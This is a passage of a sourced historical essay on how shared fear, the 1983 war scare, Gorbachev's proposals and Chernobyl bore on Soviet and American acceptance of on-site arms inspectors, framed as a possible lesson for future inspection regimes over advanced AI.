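# Shared fear and the acceptance of arms inspectors in the 1980s, and what it suggests for AI

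## What accepting inspectors meant in the early 1980s

On-site inspection means checking compliance with an agreement by sending people onto the other state's territory or into its facilities. American negotiators proposed it to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, the US inspection agency's official history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet leaders refused for most of that time but began to accept it between 1983 and 1987. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its soil, with no right to turn them away. In December 1987 it signed the INF Treaty, under which the two countries eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and opened missile sites to each other's inspectors. Once Soviet inspectors were likely to visit American plants,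 officials in Washington asked for less inspection than before.

Fear is one possible explanation. The change came after the war scare, a period of Soviet alarm about a possible American first strike that peaked in the autumn of 1983, and much of it came after the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986. If both governments accepted inspectors because they felt a shared danger, a similar danger might one day lead the United States and China to accept inspectors over advanced AI. The 1980s are weaker grounds for that hope if the cause was instead a new Soviet leader or a military balance that happened to suit both sides.

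### What satellites could and could not check

A government can monitor a rival without sending inspectors by using national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and sensors operated from outside the rival's territory. In the 1960s American negotiators held that limits on strategic weapons required inspectors. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, a study he wrote as a US Air Force colonel, Shearer (1984) described how Washington dropped this demand once reconnaissance satellites were good enough to count missile silos, submarines and bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union could then sign SALT I, the strategic arms agreement of 1972, in which each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

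Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside, so negotiators limited launchers and used a rule to count warheads. Under SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the US Senate, a missile could carry no more warheads than its owner had already tested on it. The Soviet SS-18 was therefore limited to ten, although it had room for many more. Shearer thought the arrangement had made both sides less safe. A cap on launchers encourages each side to put more warheads on each one, and a missile with ten warheads is a tempting target because one incoming warhead can destroy all ten.

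Satellites could not monitor production lines, stored missiles, or chemical weapons plants at all. Seismometers could not reliably distinguish a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Shearer argued that checking limits on any of these would require inspectors to visit the sites.

Inspectors may live beside a factory gate for years or visit a base for a day, and they may bring instruments or fly over in an aircraft. Hosts care most about whether inspectors come by invitation or on demand, because inspection on demand takes away the host's choice of whether to admit them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement among 35 states on European security, let governments choose whether to invite foreign observers to their large military exercises.

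### Why Moscow treated inspectors as spies

The Soviet Union had once favored inspection. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990), a history by two Soviet foreign ministry officials, traces the idea to a Soviet draft treaty of March 1928, which provided for international inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating. Most Western states rejected it. The US government had already told its diplomats that it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

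Nuclear weapons reversed the roles. Through the 1950s and 1960s the United States had far more of them, and Soviet leaders reasoned that foreign inspectors would map Soviet forces while no disarmament took place. Kokeyev and Androsov give the example of "open skies", President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial photography. Moscow rejected it because the photographs would help the Americans aim, and their larger force might then destroy the Soviet arsenal in a single strike. Soviet diplomats therefore insisted on disarmament first and full inspection afterwards. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev offered inspectors free access to everything once all states had disarmed completely. American negotiators wanted a control body in place before anyone gave up a weapon.

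Shearer doubted that fear of attack explained much of this. In his view, Soviet leaders worried more about losing control at home and in Eastern Europe, so they kept their own people away from foreigners. Calling inspection a cover for espionage helped them do that. Moscow also had little to gain from inspection, since it could read about American forces in congressional hearings, Pentagon reports and the trade press. Shearer was inferring motives from a distance, while Kokeyev and Androsov were serving officials with an interest in presenting the old refusal as sensible caution. But they concede that by about 1970 the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity and the danger of a disarming strike had receded, and they call the refusal, which lasted another fifteen years, an anachronism. This supports Shearer's view, because a government that kept inspectors out for military reasons should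 have relaxed as those reasons weakened.

Moscow did not refuse inspection entirely. A dispute over inspections had helped keep underground tests out of the 1963 test ban, but in 1976 Moscow signed a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions that gave American observers access to the blast sites. The treaty did not cover weapons, and the US Senate did not vote to ratify it until 1990. In January 1983, several months before the war scare reached its height, a Soviet disarmament proposal included a commitment to "international procedures" of verification "when necessary", which Shearer read as a possible shift in Moscow's position.

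### Why Washington made inspection a test of good faith

American officials began from the fact that the Soviet Union was a closed society. No Soviet legislature debated missile budgets in public, and a secret programme might go undetected for years. When strategic arms talks opened in 1969, President Nixon asked for "adequate" verification, meaning the United States could detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond. Reagan's administration asked for "effective" verification. The Los Angeles Times, in *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.*, noted in early 1987 that officials had defined the difference in practice more than on paper, by declaring provisions of nuclear test treaties insufficient when earlier administrations had accepted them.

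The American demand for inspectors was also about whether the Soviet Union could be trusted. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, said in July 1981 that Soviet unwillingness to accept verification had been the critical obstacle to arms control throughout the 1970s. In January 1983 Reagan told Congress that there was overwhelming evidence of Soviet violations of the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and that any agreement he signed would be verifiable. In that climate, refusing inspectors looked like a plan to cheat. Yet the Los Angeles Times reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged recent Soviet violations had no military significance. The violations mattered for political reasons, and the demand for inspectors was largely political too.

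Kokeyev and Androsov suspected that Western negotiators often used verification as a pretext for stalling, although they granted that some of the insistence was sincere. Shearer, looking from the American side, saw the insistence as more habit than calculation. Since 1972 the United States had shown little practical interest in inspection. Most Americans assumed the Soviets would refuse it, and few had considered what reciprocal inspections would mean for American sovereignty or for companies with trade secrets.

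### The missiles and the talks

From 1977 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 km, which put Western Europe within reach. In December 1979 NATO ministers responded by deciding to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer Moscow negotiations on this whole class of weapon. These were 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany and 464 cruise missiles for five countries. The resulting intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) talks began in 1981. Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older missiles of similar range.

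Soviet negotiators wanted to keep a force of SS-20s in Europe to match British and French missiles, and to keep the new American missiles out. They walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived. According to Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016), most analysts concluded that Moscow had counted on public protest in Western Europe to stop the deployment. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988) credits Western firmness for the eventual treaty, though the agency wrote it for senators who had to vote on ratification. The paper also records that Soviet negotiators called the American missiles "strategic, first strike" weapons, a charge that reflected the war scare as much as the bargaining.

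The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for defence against ballistic missiles, made the American arsenal look even more threatening. A defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev made a missile deal conditional on limits to SDI, but he dropped that condition in 1987.

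Separate talks, the Stockholm Conference of 1984 to 1986, dealt with troops. There, 35 states negotiated military confidence-building measures in Europe, such as advance notice of exercises. In the early 1980s Soviet diplomats preferred political declarations there. They argued that confidence-building measures needed no special verification because they destroyed no weapons, and that each state could watch the others with its own satellites. But the Soviet Union had accepted a mandate in 1983 that called for "adequate forms of verification".

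The dates below for the INF talks come from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and those for the treaty and its first inspections come mostly from a chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI |
| Autumn 1983 | The war scare is at its height |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators leave the INF talks |
| January 1984 | The Stockholm Conference opens |
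| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader; the INF talks resume |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev's disarmament programme accepts on-site inspection in principle |
| 26 April 1986 | A reactor explodes at Chernobyl |
| August 1986 | The Soviet delegate at Stockholm publicly accepts on-site inspection |
| September 1986 | The 35 states conclude the Stockholm agreement |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev meet at Reykjavik |
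| March–April 1987 | Each side presents a draft INF treaty |
| Second half of 1987 | American officers inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk |
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| 1 June 1988 | The INF Treaty enters into force |
| 1–2 July 1988 | The first INF inspectors arrive in Moscow and in California |

### Demanding inspectors, agreeing to them, receiving them

A government can demand inspectors abroad, agree to them in principle, or receive them at home, and it gives up very different amounts in each case, so that table doesn't necessarily show a single Soviet change of mind.

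A government risks little by demanding inspections while the other side is certain to refuse. It risks somewhat more by agreeing to them in principle, since the agreement is public and opponents can quote it, but this leaves the details that make inspection meaningful unsettled: which sites, how many visits, how much notice, and whether the host may refuse. The Soviet programme of January 1986, for example, endorsed inspection but named no site. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* describes a more binding agreement that September, under which any participating state could demand an inspection of suspicious troop activity and the host had to comply.

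Accepting inspectors means letting foreign officers into sensitive sites. When the United States came to accept them, it set up an agency to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors around American ones, and gave it a deputy director for counterintelligence. George Shultz, then secretary of state, said of verification in early 1987 that "when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter".

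The Stockholm rules applied in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, an area that included the most populous part of the Soviet Union but none of the United States. So the Soviet Union received American officers near Minsk in 1987, while the United States hosted no Soviet arms inspectors on its own territory until the INF Treaty took effect in the summer of 1988.

### Two kinds of fear

Fear of the rival, meaning fear of what the other side may do, often leads governments to resist inspection, as it did in 1955, when Soviet leaders saw aerial photographs as an aid to American targeting. But a government that fears a surprise attack also has a reason to want its own officers at the rival's exercises, and may agree to admit foreign officers in return.

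A shared danger is a threat that two governments each believe they both face, and each knows the other believes this. The second condition is hard to meet. If leaders in both capitals privately dread an accidental nuclear war, but each side believes the other is planning a deliberate one, their common fear gives neither a reason to trust the other's offers. The war scare began as Soviet fear of the United States. It would count as a shared danger only if American leaders came to see the risk of accidental war as their own problem too, and Soviet leaders knew that they did.

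Chernobyl was a different kind of event because no enemy caused it. It might have served as a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger credible without being a global catastrophe itself. That would not show that anyone in Moscow drew a conclusion about inspectors from it.

### Four checks on the claim that danger drove acceptance

Fear and inspectors appeared in the same decade, which proves little. Four questions can separate a cause from a coincidence.

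1. Did policy move after the event and not before? Gorbachev accepted inspection in principle three months before Chernobyl, so the accident cannot explain that step. It could still explain the move from principle to binding terms, which came with the Stockholm agreement of September 1986. Timing can rule a cause out more easily than it can establish one, since other things changed in the same months.

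2. Did officials give the danger as a reason in documents of the time? Kokeyev and Androsov write that the Soviet leadership revised its policy after realising that the arms race had brought mankind to the brink of an abyss. They wrote that in 1990, when it was the official explanation. Minutes of a meeting in 1986 would be worth more, and would be worth most if the speakers had no foreign audience to impress.

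3. Did similar dangers produce inspectors in other cases? The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the obvious comparison. If an equally frightening event led to no inspections, danger was not enough by itself, and the explanation must include whatever was present in 1986 and missing before.

4. Did both sides feel the danger, and did both accept inspectors? A shared danger should act on Washington as well as on Moscow. If American officials felt it and still cut back the inspections they would have to host, it was too weak to overcome ordinary worries about secrets. If they never felt it, then whatever moved Moscow was not a shared danger.

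## The 1983 war scare and the return to negotiation

Many senior Soviet commanders of the early 1980s had come of age in the Second World War and seen what Germany's surprise attack of June 1941 did to an unprepared army. They viewed Reagan's weapons programmes with that attack in mind. The new MX and Trident D-5 missiles were accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles and command posts on the ground. The Pershing II, due in West Germany at the end of 1983, would cut warning time to minutes. SDI might then stop any surviving missiles the Soviet Union fired back.

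### RYaN, the search for signs of an attack

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began looking for evidence that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. It called the project RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, became Soviet leader in November 1982. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its posts abroad a preliminary list of warning signs. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, to describe what the KGB planned to watch for, including full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

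Much of what Western governments learned about RYaN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. His reports were important evidence for *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House. According to the Board, KGB analysts also built a computer model to compare Soviet and American power, assuming that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model used 40,000 weighted factors and put Soviet strength in 1984 at only 45 percent of American strength.

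Gordievsky said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even when their own officers doubted it, so RYaN may have reinforced Moscow's existing fears. But Miles doubts that it frightened anyone who mattered. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and the KGB did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the KGB had not yet made the main decisions about it. Gordievsky himself later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously.

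All this makes it unlikely that the computer set off an alert, but it is weaker evidence about the worry behind the project, which American analysts traced in 1988 to concern among Soviet political leaders. Andropov seems to have feared a slower threat than a sudden strike. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security chief, that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting.

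### An airliner, a false alarm and a rehearsal for nuclear war

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet interceptor shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had entered Soviet airspace with 269 people aboard. Kryuchkov told Mielke that Soviet officers had been convinced it was a spy plane. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting on 2 September, and Kryuchkov later called the incident the most dangerous of the decade. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning satellites wrongly reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, dismissed the report as a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgment. Miles argues that commanders who expected an attack would have questioned him harder.

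NATO held the exercise Able Archer 83 from 7 to 11 November. (*War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, cited a US Air Force report to correct an earlier account that gave the start date as 2 November.) Each year, headquarters staff rehearsed, without troops, how the alliance would move from conventional to nuclear war. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) published NATO's summary of the script. In the script, an enemy called Orange, representing the Warsaw Pact, invaded several countries and used chemical weapons. NATO's side, Blue, then used nuclear weapons against targets in Eastern Europe. Orange kept advancing, and Blue used more nuclear weapons on the final morning.

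NATO later described Able Archer as routine, and its historian found no senior participant who remembered a scare. But Jones points to features that were new in 1983, including procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Participants also repeatedly referred to B-52 flights as "strikes", a slip that eavesdroppers might have misread. Able Archer closed a much larger series of manoeuvres called Autumn Forge, for which 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been first deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, told an interviewer years later that he did not remember Able Archer, but he remembered Autumn Forge and its airlift and called them NATO's most dangerous exercises.

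### The Soviet alert

Some Soviet forces went on alert several days before Able Archer began. The American general Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, had to decide how to respond. *Editorial Note*, an appendix to the State Department's documentary history of the Reagan years, reproduces his account. Perroots wrote that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany raised their readiness on the evening of 2 November. One squadron in each regiment had orders to load weapons and be ready to take off within thirty minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft would have been ready.

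The rest of the evidence arrived late. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that another Soviet air army had also gone on alert and prepared for "immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Board found that Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions around the exercise and that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. According to Jones and colleagues' summary of its findings, Warsaw Pact air forces suspended nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft free for combat.

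Perroots advised his commander not to raise the readiness of American forces because he thought the evidence was too thin. He knew only about the alert in East Germany at the time, and he later wrote that he was unsure what he would have recommended if he had known the rest. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected a Western attack to come from an alert stage called State Orange, which NATO staff were simulating that week. A real American alert then would have looked like the attack the KGB was waiting for.

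### What American intelligence made of it in 1983 and 1984

The first American assessments were calm. CIA analysts wrote on 30 December 1983 that Soviet leaders did not appear to expect a military confrontation in the near term. The analysts thought these leaders were playing up the danger of war to stop the missile deployments, divide NATO and soften American policy. The National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, included this paper in a collection on the scare.

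British officials, who had Gordievsky's reports, were more worried. Their ambassador took the matter to the State Department, where an official had already prepared a sceptical briefing meant to discourage him. Some Americans suspected that the British government was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles. The British concerns still led to a formal intelligence estimate in May 1984. Its analysts wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", reasoning that a government expecting an attack would have put more than a few air units on alert. Deep in the document, they conceded that they lacked adequate information about how Soviet leaders interpreted Western exercises. A second estimate in August repeated the main judgment.

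William Casey, the director of the CIA, was less sure. In a memorandum to Reagan on 19 June 1984, he listed unusual Soviet measures, such as delaying the rotation of troops and withdrawing military support from the harvest. Casey argued that these measures required more sacrifice than a bluff should, and so gave Soviet expressions of fear a "dimension of genuineness" that intelligence reports often did not reflect. The next day, the officials chiefly responsible for the May estimate advised him to tell colleagues that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger.

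### The 1990 review and the historians who doubt it

Perroots raised the matter again in January 1989, just before he retired, in a letter complaining that the intelligence agencies had never dealt with it properly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then spent a year investigating it. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The Board concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that the United States was seeking decisive superiority and that the chance of an American first strike was growing. It wrote that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

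The Board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It thought they should have told Reagan both that the Soviet fear might be real and that it might be propaganda, and weighed the consequences of choosing wrongly. If the fear was real and Washington ignored it, the result might be nuclear war, while taking a bluff seriously would have done much less harm. An analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda the most likely explanation, but the Board's criticism holds even if that was right.

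The Board was more cautious about Able Archer itself than later accounts suggest. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for an attack, but that it was hard to judge how concerned they were. Gordievsky, one of its sources, knew nothing about the November alert. He told his debriefers in 1985 that he had never believed in the threat himself and thought the RYaN alarm might be an internal political ploy. CIA analysts similarly suggested in 1989 that Andropov might have exaggerated the danger to win the army's support for his rise to power.

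Miles goes further and argues that no Soviet leader mistook Able Archer for an attack. Warsaw Pact staffs knew the script in advance. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were monitoring the communications that NATO would have used to order a nuclear launch. The Politburo met on 15 November and discussed domestic business. On 24 November it decided not to shoot down any more stray foreign aircraft. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came before the Politburo, and several other officials denied that anyone had expected an attack. The historians Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff and Vojtech Mastny, who have also used Eastern archives or interviewed Soviet officials, likewise reject the story of a near-war.

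This evidence varies in strength. Retired generals had reason to deny that they had panicked, and the KGB's archives remain closed. Miles stresses that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the NATO script reached nuclear use, when frightened commanders should have been most alert. But the suspension of flights that the Board recorded lasted until 10 November. The Politburo's agendas are stronger evidence. Its members had met within a day of the airliner's destruction, so they would surely have met if they thought an American attack was days away.

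The most likely account is that air force commanders took serious precautions while the political leadership expected no attack that week. A longer-term fear is easier to document. Soviet and East European officials worried throughout 1983 that the balance of power was turning against them, and Miles agrees that this worry dominated a meeting of Warsaw Pact defence ministers that November. Gorbachev said in a February 1986 speech that the postwar world had perhaps never been as explosive as in the first half of the 1980s. He believed this though he hadn't heard of Able Archer at the time, so the case that fear influenced his later decisions doesn't depend on that exercise.

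### Did fear change Reagan's policy?

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a speech on relations with the Soviet Union that was much friendlier than his earlier ones. He said the two countries' foremost common interest was to avoid war and reduce arms, and he called for dialogue. The speech came fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, so Reagan could not have been responding to him. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this was a real change of policy, caused by fear of nuclear war. She attributed the change to three experiences in the autumn of 1983: a television film, a briefing on the American war plan, and Able Archer.

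Reagan's diary supports part of her case. On 10 October he watched *The Day After*, a film in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". That autumn the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on the complete plan for nuclear war, and he described the briefing as a most sobering experience. On 16 November he noted a talk with George Shultz about setting up a direct channel to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to do so.

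But in his 18 November entry he also dismissed the film as anti-nuclear propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to continue his policy. The film had depressed him, but it had not persuaded him that the weapons build-up was a mistake.

Able Archer is the weakest part of Fischer's argument. In mid-November, Reagan could not have known the full extent of the Soviet alert, because American intelligence did not know it. His daily intelligence brief never mentioned the exercise in that period. The only witness who connects the exercise to Reagan is Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, whose memory is unreliable on this point. In 2009 McFarlane recalled that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. Two decades earlier, he had told the Board that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise.

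In a 1988 interview that State Department historians reproduce in *Editorial Note*, McFarlane gave a different explanation of the January speech. He said Reagan had always meant to build up American strength in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second, and that the speech was a natural step in that plan, not a response to reports of Soviet fear. By his account, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending, and that Washington should not be swayed in either case. McFarlane had an interest in showing that a KGB defector had not steered the president, and his timetable doesn't quite fit, since January 1984 was still in the first term. But Jack Matlock, the White House Soviet specialist who helped write the speech, concluded that same month that Soviet leaders were not overly nervous about an immediate armed confrontation and worried more about the balance of power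 in five or ten years.

Reagan's dislike of nuclear war also predated the scare. He said in a radio address in April 1982 that such a war could not be won and must never be fought. Even in his March 1983 speech calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, he expressed a wish to eliminate nuclear arsenals one day. His view of Soviet leaders probably changed in the autumn of 1983, when he began to consider that they might be frightened of him. This gave him a reason to talk to them sooner. On 14 June 1984 he wrote that perhaps "they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to explore this face to face. When he read Casey's memorandum a few days later, he called the events in it "really scary". This supports a narrower version of Fischer's thesis, in which fear brought forward negotiations that Reagan already wanted.

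### From the walkout to Geneva

The alarm at first moved Moscow away from negotiation. Twelve days after Able Archer ended, the Soviets walked out of the INF talks in protest at the new American missiles. In 1984 the leadership refused to receive a personal emissary from Reagan, and for the first time since the Second World War the army sent no trucks to help with the harvest. Casey's list of unusual measures also included tighter travel restrictions on Westerners. Soviet governments had kept foreigners at a distance for decades, and this one kept them farther away as it braced for attack.

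The return to talks began when Shultz met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, in Geneva in January 1985. They agreed on new negotiations, which opened in March and covered space weapons, strategic missiles and intermediate-range missiles. Gromyko's main concern was SDI. He told Shultz that the threat from it was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". This was fear of the rival, and it centered on a specific program that negotiation might remove. The Soviets also had more ordinary reasons to return. Their walkout had failed to stop the American missile deployments, and Reagan had just been re-elected.

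Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In a joint statement, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan had been saying since 1982. Each side also promised not to seek military superiority. This promise addressed the fear that Andropov had described to Mielke, but neither government cancelled a weapons programme to honour it.

### Two governments with different fears

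For most of this period, Washington and Moscow did not treat the danger as a shared one. Andropov had suggested doing so in June 1983, when he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war might come through miscalculation and that this was a common foe of both countries. A record of the conversation reached the White House. Yet the May 1984 estimate said that Soviet diplomats had shown no fear of an American attack in private exchanges over the previous six months. McFarlane similarly wondered why the Soviets had not raised their fear through diplomatic channels if it was real.

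The American government also kept what it knew from its allies. The National Security Archive compared the May 1984 estimate with the version Washington prepared for NATO governments and found that officials had removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction. The countries that took part in the exercise therefore had less reason to suspect that it had frightened the Soviets. American intelligence did not return to the subject until Gordievsky defected in 1985. A small group of officials received his full report that October, a month before the Geneva summit.

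So the two leaders came to Geneva with separate fears that overlapped in one respect. Soviet leaders feared that the United States was gaining the ability to strike first or dictate terms. Reagan feared nuclear war itself and, from late 1983, that Soviet paranoia might start one. In the joint statement, they publicly told each other for the first time that they regarded nuclear war as a disaster for both. The statement meets the definition of a shared danger on paper, and it came two years after the events that had alarmed Moscow most.

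### Inspectors in 1984 and 1985

The statement also promised "effective measures for verification" of any cuts in nuclear weapons, but did not mention inspectors. The Soviet Union did become more willing to accept inspection in these years, though mainly in areas peripheral to the military competition. In February 1984 Soviet diplomats said they would accept the permanent presence of international inspectors at sites where states were destroying chemical weapons. A year later the Soviet Union signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency that opened some of its civilian nuclear plants to inspection.

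These concessions are poor evidence that the war scare made Moscow more open. Both built on offers that Gromyko had made to the United Nations in June 1982, more than a year before the scare reached its height. Neither gave American officers access to Soviet missiles or troops. The Soviet Union did not agree to inspection of military exercises until August 1986, at the Stockholm talks.

The United States, meanwhile, asked for more inspection. On 23 January 1984, one week after his conciliatory speech, Reagan sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of violating arms control agreements. In April Vice President Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons, which would have let inspectors demand entry to suspect government sites at short notice. Soviet diplomats objected that this would open almost all of their industry to inspection, because the state owned it, while many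 private American companies would be exempt.

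## What Chernobyl changed in Moscow and in the West

The Soviet concessions of 1984 and 1985 did not let foreign officers near Soviet weapons. Gorbachev offered more in the winter of 1985–86, before a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The accident could have made inspectors more acceptable in two ways. A radioactive disaster on their own soil made nuclear war easier for Soviet leaders to imagine and limits on weapons more urgent. It also showed them the harm secrecy could do, because Soviet ministries had concealed the reactor's faults from the leadership, and the leadership then concealed the accident from neighbouring countries.

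### What Moscow had already offered

On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan about nuclear testing, which the Soviet Union had suspended that summer. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, he proposed that if the United States joined the halt, six other countries could monitor it with seismic instruments on their own territory, and American inspectors could visit Soviet test sites to settle any remaining doubts. Time magazine called the proposal deliberately vague, but Reagan, who had flatly refused to discuss a test ban, now suggested that experts from both sides meet to talk about verification.

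On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the first stage the superpowers would halve their strategic arsenals and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and from 1995 all five would destroy whatever remained. In his letter to Reagan setting out the plan, published by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev promised verification by national technical means and on-site inspection, and said he was willing to agree on further measures. He also offered to declare where the Soviet Union made chemical weapons and to destroy the stocks and factories under international on-site inspection, according to an English text held by Arca (2025), a Canadian digital archive.

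The nuclear plan came from the General Staff, the Soviet military high command. The National Security Archive (2016) dates it to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Akhromeyev, by then chief of the General Staff, raised the idea with Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, and had a few officers draft it in secret. According to Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev, the drafters thought Washington was almost certain to refuse. They wanted a strong negotiating position and a propaganda success. If the Americans did accept, Akhromeyev reasoned, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. The drafters risked little by offering inspectors in a plan they expected to fail. Gorbachev, however, thought Reagan might agree, and by adopting the generals' draft he committed them to deep cuts.

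Officials in Washington disagreed about how to respond. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, saw the plan as an attempt to end SDI, and his assistant secretary Richard Perle called a world without nuclear weapons "a total delusion". Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000 to eliminate the weapons. In his reply of 22 February, *Letter from Reagan to Gorbachev* (1986), he asked for the "most stringent verification" and welcomed Gorbachev's willingness to use on-site inspection. But he took up only one part of the plan, the elimination of intermediate-range missiles.

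In April Soviet negotiators said that foreign inspectors could watch the destruction of chemical weapons and of the plants that made them. The Los Angeles Times' *A Valuable Lesson in Soviet Secrecy*, an editorial from early May, pointed out that the offer covered only the plants Moscow chose to declare. The 1985 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the same limit, since the Soviet government decided which civilian reactors to list. Before the accident, Moscow had endorsed inspection for nuclear testing, nuclear disarmament and chemical weapons, but it had not yet let another government choose a military site and demand entry.

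### The accident and the silence that followed

The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam would spin long enough to power the plant until the emergency diesel generators started. They had disabled several safety systems, and they ran the reactor at very low power with too few control rods in the core. This was dangerous because of the reactor's design. When the cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up and produced more steam. At 1:23 a.m. the reactor ran out of control and blew apart. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), a translation of excerpts from the official record, Boris Shcherbina, who led the official inquiry, blamed the operators first and the design second.

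Soviet leaders heard about the accident within hours. In the energy ministry's first report to them, included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), officials wrote that the fire was out and evacuation was unnecessary. But the CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987) concluded that the leadership had the channels to find out more. Army chemical troops were measuring radiation near the plant by that evening, and by ten the next morning officials were planning the evacuation of Pripyat, the plant's town of 47,000 people.

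The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until Monday 28 April, when Sweden asked about unusually high radioactivity. TASS, the state news agency, first issued a one-paragraph report, followed by a long account of nuclear accidents in America.

Gorbachev did not speak in public until 14 May, when he claimed in a television address, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (1986), that the government had passed on reliable information as soon as it had any. He said 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. But two days earlier the Politburo group managing the disaster had recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. The health ministry had just raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. These figures stayed secret until the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, then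 a member of parliament, copied the group's minutes in 1991.

### A nuclear disaster at home

Gorbachev used the television address to connect the accident with nuclear war. He said Chernobyl had shown again "what an abyss will open" if such a war came, as translated in the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Says the 'Worst Is Over,' Blasts West 'Lies'*. He extended the Soviet halt in nuclear testing to 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and repeated an offer to meet Reagan and agree on a test ban. A Western diplomat in Moscow dismissed the connection as "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage" of the disaster, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*.

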